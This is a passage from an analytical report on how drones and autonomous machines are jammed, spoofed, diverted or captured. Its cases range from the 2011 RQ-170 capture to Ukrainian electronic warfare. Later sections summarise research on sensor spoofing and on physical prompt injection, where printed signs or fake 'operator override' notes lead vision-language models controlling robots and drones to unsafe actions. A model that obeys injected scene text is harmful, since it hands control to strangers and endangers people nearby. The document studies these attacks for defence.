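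Companies have good reasons not to publish how they secure these links, so outsiders can judge the general design better than the defences. Message authentication and narrow permissions matter as they do for drones. A fleet also needs a rule that nobody can send an instruction to every car without a second person's approval.

Even with those precautions, if cars need remote help to get past an obstacle, an attacker could leave many of them waiting in the road by cutting the link or flooding the help desk with requests. The attack would be much less disruptive if the cars could pull over without help.

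## What has been diverted or captured in real conflicts?

Researchers who take over a drone usually publish how they did it, but governments and armies rarely do, and most have a reason to exaggerate or hide what happened. Often only part of a case is certain. Iran obtained an American stealth drone in 2011, for example, but nobody outside a few agencies knows how.

### The American drone in Iran

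In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US surveillance drone, near Kashmar in the north-east of the country. Iranian television showed an aircraft that looked almost intact. The US government confirmed the capture on 12 December by asking for the drone back.

Iran credited its cyberwarfare unit with capturing the drone. An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a fuller account that month, summarised by Shepard and colleagues. The engineer said that Iran jammed the drone's links to its operators, which caused it to switch to a mode that relied on GPS alone to return to its base in Afghanistan. Iran then sent false coordinates, so the drone landed in Iran while its autopilot calculated that it was near its base. If this account is true, the attack progressed from denial to takeover to capture.

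The American account changed within days. The military first said it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. Officials then acknowledged that the drone belonged to the CIA and had come down in or near Iranian airspace. They said they had no sign that hostile fire had brought it down. Some claimed that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. None of this rules out jamming, and at least one US source conceded that Iran could have interrupted the link.

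Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. The conjecture that Iran forced it back onto civil signals answers this objection only if the drone's designers had allowed such a fallback. American aeronautical engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which radio jamming cannot affect.

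The distances make the second objection stronger. Video that Iran released in 2013, supposedly from the drone's memory, showed it landing at Kandahar, about 800 km from Kashmar. An autopilot heading for Kandahar would land near Kashmar only if its position estimate were wrong by about that distance. Shifting the estimate at 1 metre per second would take about nine days. Iran would instead have needed to make the estimate jump by a huge distance, and the drone's software would have had to accept the jump even though the inertial sensors contradicted it. Bad software might accept it, as some consumer drones in the South Korean tests accepted a false position after losing their satellite signals, but there is no public evidence that the RQ-170 would have.

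A simpler explanation is that the drone lost its link, through jamming or a fault, and then came down fairly gently by itself. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, thought the intact airframe pointed to either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. Both are consistent with this explanation, and Iran need not have steered the drone in either case. Iran's capture of the drone is proven, and it may have jammed the link, but a takeover is unproven.

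Iran benefited from the capture whichever explanation is right. It later built drones that resembled the RQ-170. Israel shot one down in February 2018, and Israeli media reported that it was largely based on the American design.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

The drones that strayed into NATO airspace in 2026 are much better evidence of diversion, because several governments tracked them and some came down on allied soil. Livingstone describes three incidents. On 7 May a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot one down over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert in Vilnius, Lithuania, sent people into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

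Lithuania gave its explanation the following week. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said Russia had increased its spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said the antennae could reach 450 km, enough to cover all three Baltic states, most of Poland and parts of Finland and Sweden, but didn't explain how the regulator had measured this. Russia has frequently denied such accusations.

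The number of antennae is plausible and hard for outsiders to check. The reach is easier to test, because a satellite navigation receiver generally has to be in line of sight of a spoofer. The horizon distances of the two antennas add up, so the greatest range in kilometres is roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{transmitter}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{receiver}}}\right)$$

with both heights in metres. Suppose the antenna stands on a 100-metre mast near the edge of Kaliningrad:

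| Distance | Roughly as far as | Minimum height of the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | Klaipėda, a Lithuanian port | 5 m |
| 155 km | Vilnius | 770 m |
| 300 km | The nearest part of Estonia | 4,000 m |
| 450 km | Lithuania's figure for the reach | 10,000 m |

The first row fits Kuliesius's report that online bus timetables in Klaipėda, which rely on GPS to track the buses, stop working when the interference peaks. The last row is the cruising height of an airliner, so the 450 km figure may well be accurate for airliners, but we can infer little from it about strike drones, which often fly low to avoid radar.

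Kaliningrad's transmitters could therefore divert a drone near Lithuania, but they are unlikely to have diverted one over Estonia unless it was flying very high or Russia had put a transmitter on an aircraft. A transmitter on the Russian mainland is a more likely cause. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) again linked Kaliningrad to changes in the drones' flight paths in November, alongside an interference map from the flight-tracking company AirNav. Such maps usually rely on data from airliners, so they have the same problem.

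In 24 Kanal's *Никогда не просили* ("We never asked", 2026), Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi says that Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets only through Russian airspace, and that incidents can happen when Russian electronic warfare changes their course there. This explanation doesn't depend on Kaliningrad, and the geography supports it. The night before, while Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, alerts had gone out in Latvian and Lithuanian border areas and a drone had apparently entered Finnish airspace. Ust-Luga is less than 40 km from Estonia, so a drone attacking it doesn't have to stray far to cross a border.

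That also weakens the case that the incursions were deliberate. Kuliesius said interference with mobile phone networks near Kaliningrad spiked during Ukrainian drone attacks, as one would expect if Russia were mainly protecting its ports and refineries, though it could still welcome the side effect. Either way, the drones were diverted, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Russia chose the oil depot.

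Flight logs from the drones might establish the cause. Autopilots often record each sensor's readings, and a growing gap between the satellite and inertial positions would be strong evidence of spoofing. The governments' public statements are based on radar tracks, interference measurements and the origin of the wreckage. Together, this evidence makes diversion very likely but does not prove it for any single drone.

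### Russia's reply

Russia explains the same flights differently, saying that the Baltic states let them through. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that studies disinformation, says Russian officials and friendly media began pushing this accusation in 2026, according to 15min's *„Debunk.org“: Kremliaus propagandos arsenale*.

By early July, Russia was officially accusing the Baltic states of providing air corridors. *Страны Балтии передали в МИД РФ заявление* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that deputy foreign minister Mikhail Galuzin claimed to have verified information that they had done so. The Baltic embassies in Moscow handed over a joint denial; their foreign ministers had also issued one in April. When a journalist asked the Kremlin two days later whether it would present its evidence, it replied that Russia knew well where the drones flew from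 and how, according to Sputnik Georgia (2026), a Russian state outlet.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone manufacturer, made the most specific version of the claim. He told the state news agency TASS that when Ukraine attacked the Leningrad region on the night of 18 October, Latvia closed Riga airport and announced a threat in its airspace minutes before the drones flew over. Re:Baltica's *Kremlis atdzīvina melus par Baltijas dronu koridoru* (2026) found that the airport never closed and that Latvia's alert ran from 7.40 to 8.12 in the morning. Ukrainian media reported the attack from 2.50, and the Leningrad region's governor reported the first drones at 1.29, more than six hours before the alert.

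This disproves Kuzyakin's version but not the general accusation, for which Estonia's conduct in November gave Russia a better argument. RT en Español's *Estonia reconoce que no interceptó drones ucranianos* (2026) reports that an Estonian colonel, Aron Kalmus, said drones had spent a few minutes in Estonian airspace while the military monitored them. RT, a Russian state media outlet, presented this as an admission. But a few minutes is very little time to identify a drone and shoot it down safely, so the colonel's statement fits a stray drone at least as well as a secret corridor.

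On 23 November Russia's foreign ministry summoned Estonia's representative in Moscow. It accused Estonia of letting Ukraine use its airspace "on the quiet" and called this and other actions close to "triggering open war", according to The Straits Times' *Moscow accuses Estonia of hostile actions on ‘verge of triggering open war’* (2026). Estonia replied that it had never allowed another country to use its territory for military operations and never would. The ministry also said it had "objectively documented" the flights, Meduza's *Russia protests Estonia’s planned land border closure* (2026) reports. Such documentation shows that a drone was there, which the Baltic states often confirm themselves, but not that anyone gave permission. Permission is also hard to reconcile with a NATO jet shooting one of the drones down.

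In August Lithuanian intelligence warned that Russia might use captured Ukrainian drones to stage a provocation in the region. RT's *Свежая порция страшилок* ("A fresh batch of scare stories", 2026) dismissed the warning. None of the incidents described here is known to have been staged this way, but the wreck of a captured drone that Russia had relaunched would look much like the wreck of one it had diverted, so the wreckage alone may not show which happened.

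### How many Russian drones has Ukraine diverted?

Ukraine also diverts drones, and on a larger scale. In November 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then its commander-in-chief, described Pokrova, a system meant to jam satellite navigation signals or replace them with false ones along the front and over most of the country. A Russian drone that navigated by satellite would then fly to the wrong place.

There is no good public count of how often electronic warfare diverts or captures drones. The closest is the count, in the Ukrainian air force's daily reports in late 2024, of drones that disappeared from its tracking without being shot down. On the night of 26 November 2024, it reported 188 drones launched, 76 shot down and about 95 that disappeared, probably because of electronic warfare. A few more flew on to Belarus.

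Not all of these losses are due to Pokrova, so they don't amount to a 50% success rate for it. Some of the drones Russia launches are cheap decoys that may run out of fuel, while others break down or drop below the radar's view. "Lost" also covers both denial and diversion, since it includes jammed drones that crash and spoofed drones that fly into the wrong region.

More recent figures are mostly about interception. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) charts weekly launches and interceptions up to October. Russia launched 2,500 drones between 11 and 17 May. Its use of jet-powered drones rose from around 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and from June onwards Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of the total. In December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that the country was shooting down 80% of the jet drones, but he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful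 situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

At November's expected rate of up to 6,500 jet drones a month, that 20% would be up to 1,300 drones. Some hit their targets and others missed, but the interception rate doesn't measure how many missed because of electronic warfare, so these numbers can't establish whether Ukraine diverts more or fewer drones than it did two years ago.

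An air defence crew can count a drone as shot down when they see it explode or find the wreck. Diverted drones are harder to count, partly because the crew would need to know where each one was going, and usually only the Russian planners know that.

Ukraine has built further systems since Pokrova, including Lima, which helps protect Kyiv from missiles. According to Shulman (2026), in *How the Lima EW system helps protect Kyiv from Russian missiles*, jamming starts five seconds after an air raid alert. Switching the system on only when needed presumably avoids disrupting the city's own phones and vehicles, but it also makes the defence depend on a timely warning.

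### One brigade's methods

Secret, the officer who oversees electronic warfare for Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, gives the most detailed account of what a single unit does, describing individual techniques rather than totals.

Laichter and Moroziuk explain that the brigade can trap drones that turn back when they lose their signal. The unit jams the drone until it retreats, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. This falls between denial and takeover, because the brigade decides roughly where the drone spends its last hour but can only trigger the two movements that Russia programmed. The trap doesn't work on drones that keep going when jammed, as some do.

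With the other technique, the brigade could for a time imitate the drone's operator and send a command to reconnect. The drone then disconnected from its real operator, failed to find a new one and fell to the ground. Laichter and Moroziuk call this spoofing, but this report calls it a forged command because the brigade deceived the control link rather than satellite navigation.

This is the closest case to a takeover in the Ukrainian record, although the brigade describes using a forged command to deny the enemy use of the drone rather than to take it over. The drone accepted the brigade's order, so its link either had no message authentication or had some that the brigade could get around. This doesn't establish that the brigade could have sent other orders, such as a new destination. A link can protect its flight commands but leave its connection messages unprotected, as older Wi-Fi networks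 did, and SkyJack needed a separate step to become the new pilot after disconnecting the old one.

Secret also showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after the unit set up its equipment at one position. The later maps showed drones avoiding that position. If the maps are representative, the jammer protected the area without bringing down any drones, and forced them onto longer routes that used more fuel. But Russian planners chose those routes, so this doesn't count as diversion, and the drones may have flown over other people instead.

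All of this comes from one officer describing their own unit, at locations the army keeps secret. The techniques are believable because each relies on a weakness that researchers have demonstrated elsewhere, but how often they worked is unknown.

### Why jamming can't redirect the drones reaching Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare can neither bring down nor redirect the drones reaching Kyiv. This seems to contradict the premise of Pokrova.

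The two views can be reconciled because the drones have changed. False satellite signals divert a drone only if its autopilot uses them. In October, Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran drones could navigate by comparing the terrain with stored images. Such a drone can ignore its satellite receiver, and spoofing can't divert it when it does. Beskrestnov is probably right about the drones now reaching Kyiv, and Zaluzhnyi's plan made sense for the simpler ones of 2023.

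What a drone does after jamming depends on its software. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's account that a Shahed normally responds to losing remote guidance by searching for a target until its fuel runs out. On 2 December Russia used a different algorithm, and the drones struck more or less anywhere. The jamming was much the same in both cases, but Russia had changed how the drones responded to it. Because the defenders did not control that response, this was denial in the strict sense.

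That day 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House, the German embassy and 37 vehicles, among other things. The damage looks random, as Beskrestnov says it was, but it can't show on its own what the drones were targeting. Falling debris from drones that air defence had hit could produce a similar pattern, and Russia may have wanted to hit some of these places.

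Beskrestnov also had reasons to put it this way. If Ukraine's jammers can't redirect a drone, they can't have sent one into an apartment block, which matters when deciding who is responsible for a diverted drone. The statement, as Stanovych reports it, emphasizes imported missiles, so it also serves as an appeal to the countries that make them. Neither motive makes the statement false, and a spokesman who only wanted to flatter Ukraine's electronic warfare would probably not have listed so many things it can't do.

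### How rare is takeover?

None of these cases is a proven takeover, though the RQ-170 might be one. The brigade's forged command went through the channel a takeover would use, but it ended in a crash. Denial or diversion is enough to explain the evidence in the other cases.

Armies have reason not to disclose a successful takeover, because the enemy could end it with a software patch. "Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. Secret described the false reconnect command in the past tense, so the brigade may have felt free to discuss it because it no longer worked. If that is typical, the public record consists largely of expired methods and is better evidence of what armies could do a year or two ago than of what they can do now.

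Secrecy could hide a few takeovers a month, but probably not the routine takeover of long-range drones. If Ukraine had taken over one in a hundred of the long-range drones that Russia launched in the week of 11 May, 25 would have landed under Ukrainian control. Some would have come down where people could film them, and Ukraine would have been tempted to show off at least one, as Iran did.

The same argument is weaker for small drones at the front. They fly in far greater numbers, few civilians are there to see them, and a hijacked one that crashes looks like any other wreck. Some also have simpler control links. If takeovers are happening regularly anywhere in this war, they are most likely happening to these drones.

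Propaganda pushes the record in the other direction. Public claims tend to overstate how much control anyone had, because governments benefit from accounts in which somebody was in control. Iran gained more prestige from claiming to have outwitted the CIA's drone than it would have from finding one that had malfunctioned. Lithuania benefits from presenting Russian interference as an attack on NATO, while Russia benefits from presenting stray drones as NATO's participation in the war.

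The side that lost a drone often can't correct a false account of the loss, even if it wants to be honest, because the operator may not know whether the drone was jammed, shot down or hijacked. All three may look the same on the operator's screen, where the picture freezes and the telemetry stops. The CIA may have had little more than that to go on when it lost a drone in 2011.

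## Does onboard AI remove the danger or move it?

Jamming could not redirect the drones that reached Kyiv on 2 December because they were flying on onboard guidance. Autonomy can protect a machine in this way. If it navigates by camera and finishes its task alone, it has no control link to jam or hijack, and it can ignore forged satellite signals. But it still relies on its cameras and motion sensors, so an attacker can try to deceive those instead. Its owner may also be unable to call it back.

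### Finding the way by camera

Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones can navigate with an image-matching system called Susanin. Beskrestnov and Ukrainian military intelligence each described it in October 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. The drone's computer matches the view from its camera with terrain images loaded before launch. Beskrestnov said ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation.

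Between the places where it checks the picture, the drone relies on its inertial sensors. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount $b$, the position error after time $t$ is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.005 metres per second squared, about 0.05% of gravity, and the drone cruises at 450 km/h. After five minutes it has flown 37.5 km and its position estimate is off by about 225 metres. After ten minutes it has flown 75 km and the error is 900 metres. The next check has to come before the drone drifts out of the area its stored pictures cover.

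Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, draws partly on Russian Telegram channels to explain where navigation by stored pictures fails. It has the usual trouble with fog, darkness and open water. Steppe also has too little detail, so planners put no checks there. New buildings, floods or felled forests can make the stored pictures out of date.

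Defenders can create some of these conditions. In October an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to mask its lights, starting with roads and highways (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). A lit road is an obvious landmark at night. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which a blackout would not affect.

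Darkness or smoke only denies the drone an image match. To divert it, a defender would have to make one stretch of country look like another, which is hardly practical over many square kilometres. On long flights, image matching therefore removes the easy means of diversion that false satellite signals provided.

The drone still uses some radio signals. Satellite fixes narrow the area Susanin has to search for a match, so a false fix could make it search in the wrong place. It would probably find no match there and continue on inertial sensors. The newest Geran-5 also carries a mesh modem, which suggests Russia still wants to steer it when possible.

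### The last kilometre

Small FPV drones use onboard AI for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies by video, selects a target on the screen and flips a switch. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and flies the drone into it, even if the link fails.

The timing of the lock-on matters because jammers often protect only a small area. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the US think tank CSIS, the portable jammers around valuable Russian equipment have a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and software can recognise targets from an average of 1 km away in combat. A drone that locks on at that distance no longer needs its pilot when it reaches the jamming. To extend the same strength of jamming from 300 metres to 1 km, the defender would need about 11 times the power.

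CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20% with manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the midpoints of those ranges differ by a factor of five. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50% of the time, so autonomous navigation would multiply their success rate by only 1.4 to 2.7.

These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* quotes a similar figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module for about $70. He said preliminary results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

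None of these numbers comes from a published controlled trial. A fair comparison would count every drone launched, including those that lose video before the pilot finds a target and so never use the guidance. If the 80% covers only drones that locked on, it overstates the benefit. It is much easier to believe that the guidance helps than that it helps this much, because it takes over where jamming and hills most often cut the pilot off.

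Ukraine has committed to onboard AI. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The Kyiv Independent describes last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPV drones.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones using machine learning still depended on an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. Cutting the link before the operator has chosen a target can therefore still stop the drone's attack.

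The camera can also fail without enemy interference. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which light rain blurred a strike drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the target car.

### Moving the ground under a drone

Many small drones use a downward-looking camera to hover. The software follows points on the ground from one picture to the next, a method called optical flow. If the ground seems to slide east, the software registers this as westward drift and flies the drone east to correct it.

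Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* that an attacker could steer a drone by changing what its camera saw on the ground. Two consumer drones, an AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter, responded to the false motion. When false satellite signals make a drone appear to drift, it moves in the opposite direction, but it follows a moving pattern of light.

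How closely it follows depends on how many of the tracked points belong to the attacker. Suppose the pattern moves at speed $v$ and supplies a fraction $f$ of the points, and the software averages them all. The drone settles at the speed $u$ at which the average motion looks like zero:

$$f(v-u) + (1-f)(-u) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = fv$$

Without a defence, an attacker who controls 60% of the points drags the drone along at 60% of the pattern's speed. Davidson and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps the largest group of points that agree and discards the rest. This stops an attacker who controls 40% of the points, but if the attacker controls 60%, the defence discards the real ground's points and the drone follows the pattern at full speed. The attack also needs a low-flying drone and light bright enough to stand out from the real ground, so it is far more practical in a warehouse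 than on a battlefield.

### Sound in the motion sensors

A drone that rejects data from both satellites and cameras relies on its gyroscopes and accelerometers. These contain tiny vibrating or spring-mounted parts, which sound at the right pitch can shake through resonance.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 kinds of gyroscope and found seven that resonated in response to sound. They played sound at two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed, but the speaker was attached to the drone. They estimated that a far louder source might work from nearly 40 metres, but they didn't crash a drone from that distance.

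*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) went beyond denial, such as crashing a drone, and showed that sound can control an accelerometer's output. Of the 20 models tested, sound could bias the readings of 75%, and the team could control the output of 65%. They also drove a toy car by playing sound to the phone that controlled it. Better filtering of the sensor signal and less predictable sampling both make this harder. Steering a drone outdoors would also require the sound to stay matched to one moving sensor, so this looks like a poor way to take over a drone and a more plausible way to crash one at close range.

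### When one sensor outweighs the rest

Driverless cars combine several sources of position, so a satellite error should matter little if laser (lidar) scans of the street show a different position. Shen, Won and colleagues tested that assumption in *Drift with Devil* (2020), using the positioning software from Baidu's Apollo driverless-car system. The software combines satellite fixes, inertial sensor readings and lidar scans matched to a detailed map.

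Like a drone's filter, such software gives more weight to the source with the smaller assumed error. Suppose it has only two sources, and assumes a typical error of 10 cm for lidar and 1 metre for the satellite fix. The satellite fix then gets a weight of about 1%, so a false offset of 10 metres in it moves the car's estimated position by 10 cm. If the lidar's assumed error rises to 2 metres, the satellite fix's weight rises to 80% and the same offset moves the estimate by 8 metres. After that, the correct lidar position may be so far from the estimate that the software rejects it.

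The attacker waits for such a moment by following the car and transmitting a small constant offset, watching for the car to shift sideways more than it should. The attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On recordings of real drives, with the best settings for each, the attack pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen in advance, it succeeded a little over 80% of the time on average.

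The researchers calculated these results from recorded sensor data and did not run a car off a road. They also assumed that the attacker could spoof the car accurately while driving behind it. But the car had more independent sensors than most drones carry, and one forged source still overrode the others when their readings were briefly uncertain.

### Signs that a machine obeys

Some newer robots and drones leave decisions to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The model can read words in the scene and may treat them as instructions.

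In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied what a sign could make these machines do. A language model proposed short phrases, and a search program tried them in different colours on many pictures of a scene, keeping the combinations that worked most often. The team tested the results on pictures the search had not used, and also printed signs for a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

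| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driverless car choosing its next move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

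GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes unprompted. InternVL2.5 often did, so the sign itself added only about 18 percentage points to its driving errors.

In a flight simulation, the drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign. When a sign said the other roof was safe, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. If the attacker owns that roof, they have taken over and captured the drone without any radio attack.

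The robot car's model, GPT-4o, identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe, so better perception would not have prevented the error.

The attacker needs to know roughly what instructions the machine has and to practise on the same model. The machine also has to be able to read. Susanin and the lock-on software in FPV drones match shapes and patterns, so a written order does not affect them. Signs are a greater threat to delivery drones, household robots and cars that use language models.

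A simpler attack can work too. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables, and gave photographs of the table to three models. The 20 notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes made to look like official overrides worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model.

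The researchers split each rate into how often a model mentioned the note and how often it obeyed a note it had mentioned:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed if mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o was protected mainly because it often overlooked the note, and a more conspicuous note might remove that protection. Qwen's refusals are more reassuring. Clearer orders didn't necessarily help. Gemini's failure rate was 41.2% when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the order only named a basket, apparently because the notes could alter a stated rule.

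Simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut GPT-4o's rate to 6.7%, and having it check the plan in a separate step cut it to 4.1%. Software that painted over all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. But Samarakoon and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the defences, and painting over all text makes a robot little use for tasks that require reading, such as sorting medicines.

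Robots need to act on some signs and ignore others. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes both kinds of error in a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The arm ignored a handwritten warning that a toy's paint was wet, and it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop". A filter that checks whether text is relevant to the task handled both cases correctly. Two staged cases are limited evidence, but filtering by relevance is more promising than ignoring all text. Burbano and colleagues reach a similar view, since a driverless car has to obey a road worker's sign even though it can't check who the worker is.

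Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to current machines. Greater ability alone may not make a model more resistant. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked better on new pictures with GPT-4o because it was better at reading. Qwen's result under the same conditions suggests that resistance depends more on how a model weighs a stranger's words against its operator's than on its ability.

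### A check that doesn't read

Another defence accepts that the AI may be fooled and puts a simpler program between it and the motors. This safety filter changes a movement only when it would bring the robot too close to something. One common kind uses a number $\phi$, which is negative while the robot keeps its distance, and allows only movements for which

$$\dot{\phi} \leq -\lambda\phi$$

Here $\dot{\phi}$ is how fast $\phi$ is changing and $\lambda$ is a setting. If $\lambda$ is 2 per second, an arm with half a metre to spare may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one with 10 cm to spare at up to 20 cm per second. A written note can't change the limits the filter enforces.

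Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found another way around the filter. The right settings depend on the task and the room, and the filter considers only the current step, so it can avoid one obstacle by moving the robot into a corner from which no safe movement exists. An attacker only has to make an ordinary user request during an errand, such as asking for a glass of water from the next room. The robot would have completed the original errand safely, but the detour leads to a collision.

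Their search program found such requests for all seven filters they tested, and made a real Unitree G1 humanoid collide. They assumed the robot accepts tasks from several people and fits new ones into its schedule, as a hospital or restaurant robot might. A filter that plans several steps ahead should do better, though it needs more computing time.

### Keeping a way to call it back

If any of these attacks succeeds, the owner will want to stop the machine. This requires a communication channel, which an attacker can jam or whose key they can try to steal. Removing the channel protects the machine from both attacks, but then nobody can intervene.

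The designer also has to decide what silence means. The machine can continue unless it receives an order to stop, or stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Assuming that messages carry proper authentication, the choices work out like this:

| Design | If an attacker jams it | If an attacker has the key | If the machine is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | It continues | There is no key | Nobody can stop it |
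| Continues unless told to stop | It continues, and the owner can't stop it | The attacker can stop it | The owner can stop it if the link works |
| Stops without fresh permission | It stops | The attacker may keep it going | The owner can stop it by staying silent |

No design in the table does well in every column. The second fails if the attacker both deceives and jams the machine, and the third lets anyone with a jammer end the mission. A channel that carries only a stop order is still far safer than a full control link, because someone who steals its key can stop the machine but can't take control of it.

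The third design is reasonable for most civilian machines. A driverless car can pull over and a warehouse robot can stand still. A delivery drone needs some contact after take-off anyway, to receive new flight restrictions. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that authorities may restrict flying at short notice, for example over an event with a large crowd.

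Armies are less willing to accept a weapon that any jammer can stop. CSIS found that Ukraine lets operators override autonomous functions, but one widely used guidance system lets the pilot adjust the final dive only if the communication link still works. The jamming that makes autonomy most useful may therefore also prevent the pilot from overriding it.

This matters more the farther the weapon flies alone. One guidance kit that CSIS describes works for up to 3 km after the pilot chooses a target, so a mistake can do harm only nearby and within a few minutes. A Geran-5 has a range of 1,000 km and could be airborne for more than two hours. Limits on time and area can reduce the danger without any link, but an area limit fails if the drone's position reading is wrong. A time limit is harder to defeat, provided nobody outside can reset the drone's clock.

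### The Pentagon's rule

CSIS notes that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An FPV drone with last-mile guidance falls outside that definition because its pilot selects the target.

Under the January 2023 revision of the directive, when communications fail or degrade, such semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already chosen. A drone that has locked on to a chosen target may therefore finish its attack. A Shahed that loses remote guidance and starts searching for a target, as Beskrestnov described, would break the rule if it were an American semi-autonomous weapon.

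Fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, have to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they have to break off or get an operator's input. A jammed weapon can't reach an operator, so it would have to break off.

Both rules depend on the machine correctly identifying objects and its own location. A drone that mistakes one building for another can strike the wrong one while its software identifies it as the target the operator chose. The revision does require testing against opponents who use realistic countermeasures, the requirement most relevant to attacks through the sensors.

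### Many copies of one mistake

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive's first version, raised a broader worry in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). If one soldier misjudges a situation, the next may judge it differently, but identical autonomous weapons would tend to repeat the error wherever the same conditions arose. An enemy who learned to deceive or hack one could do the same to the others. In the worst case, the weapons would keep attacking the wrong targets until they ran out of ammunition.

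The notes on the sorting table are a small test of Scharre's argument. Some notes worked every time under certain orders, and others never worked, so a hundred identical robots shown the same note would mostly all obey it or all ignore it, as he predicts. GPT-4o's rate of 27% therefore doesn't mean that 27 robots out of 100 would obey any given note. The researchers had set the models to answer as consistently as possible, which exaggerates the pattern, but rearranging the table made little difference.

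Using different models in a fleet gives some protection. One note worked on Gemini every time under two of the three orders and never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen, so a mixed fleet would have lost only its Gemini robots. But models from different makers can share a weakness. A fake operator override succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across the three models.

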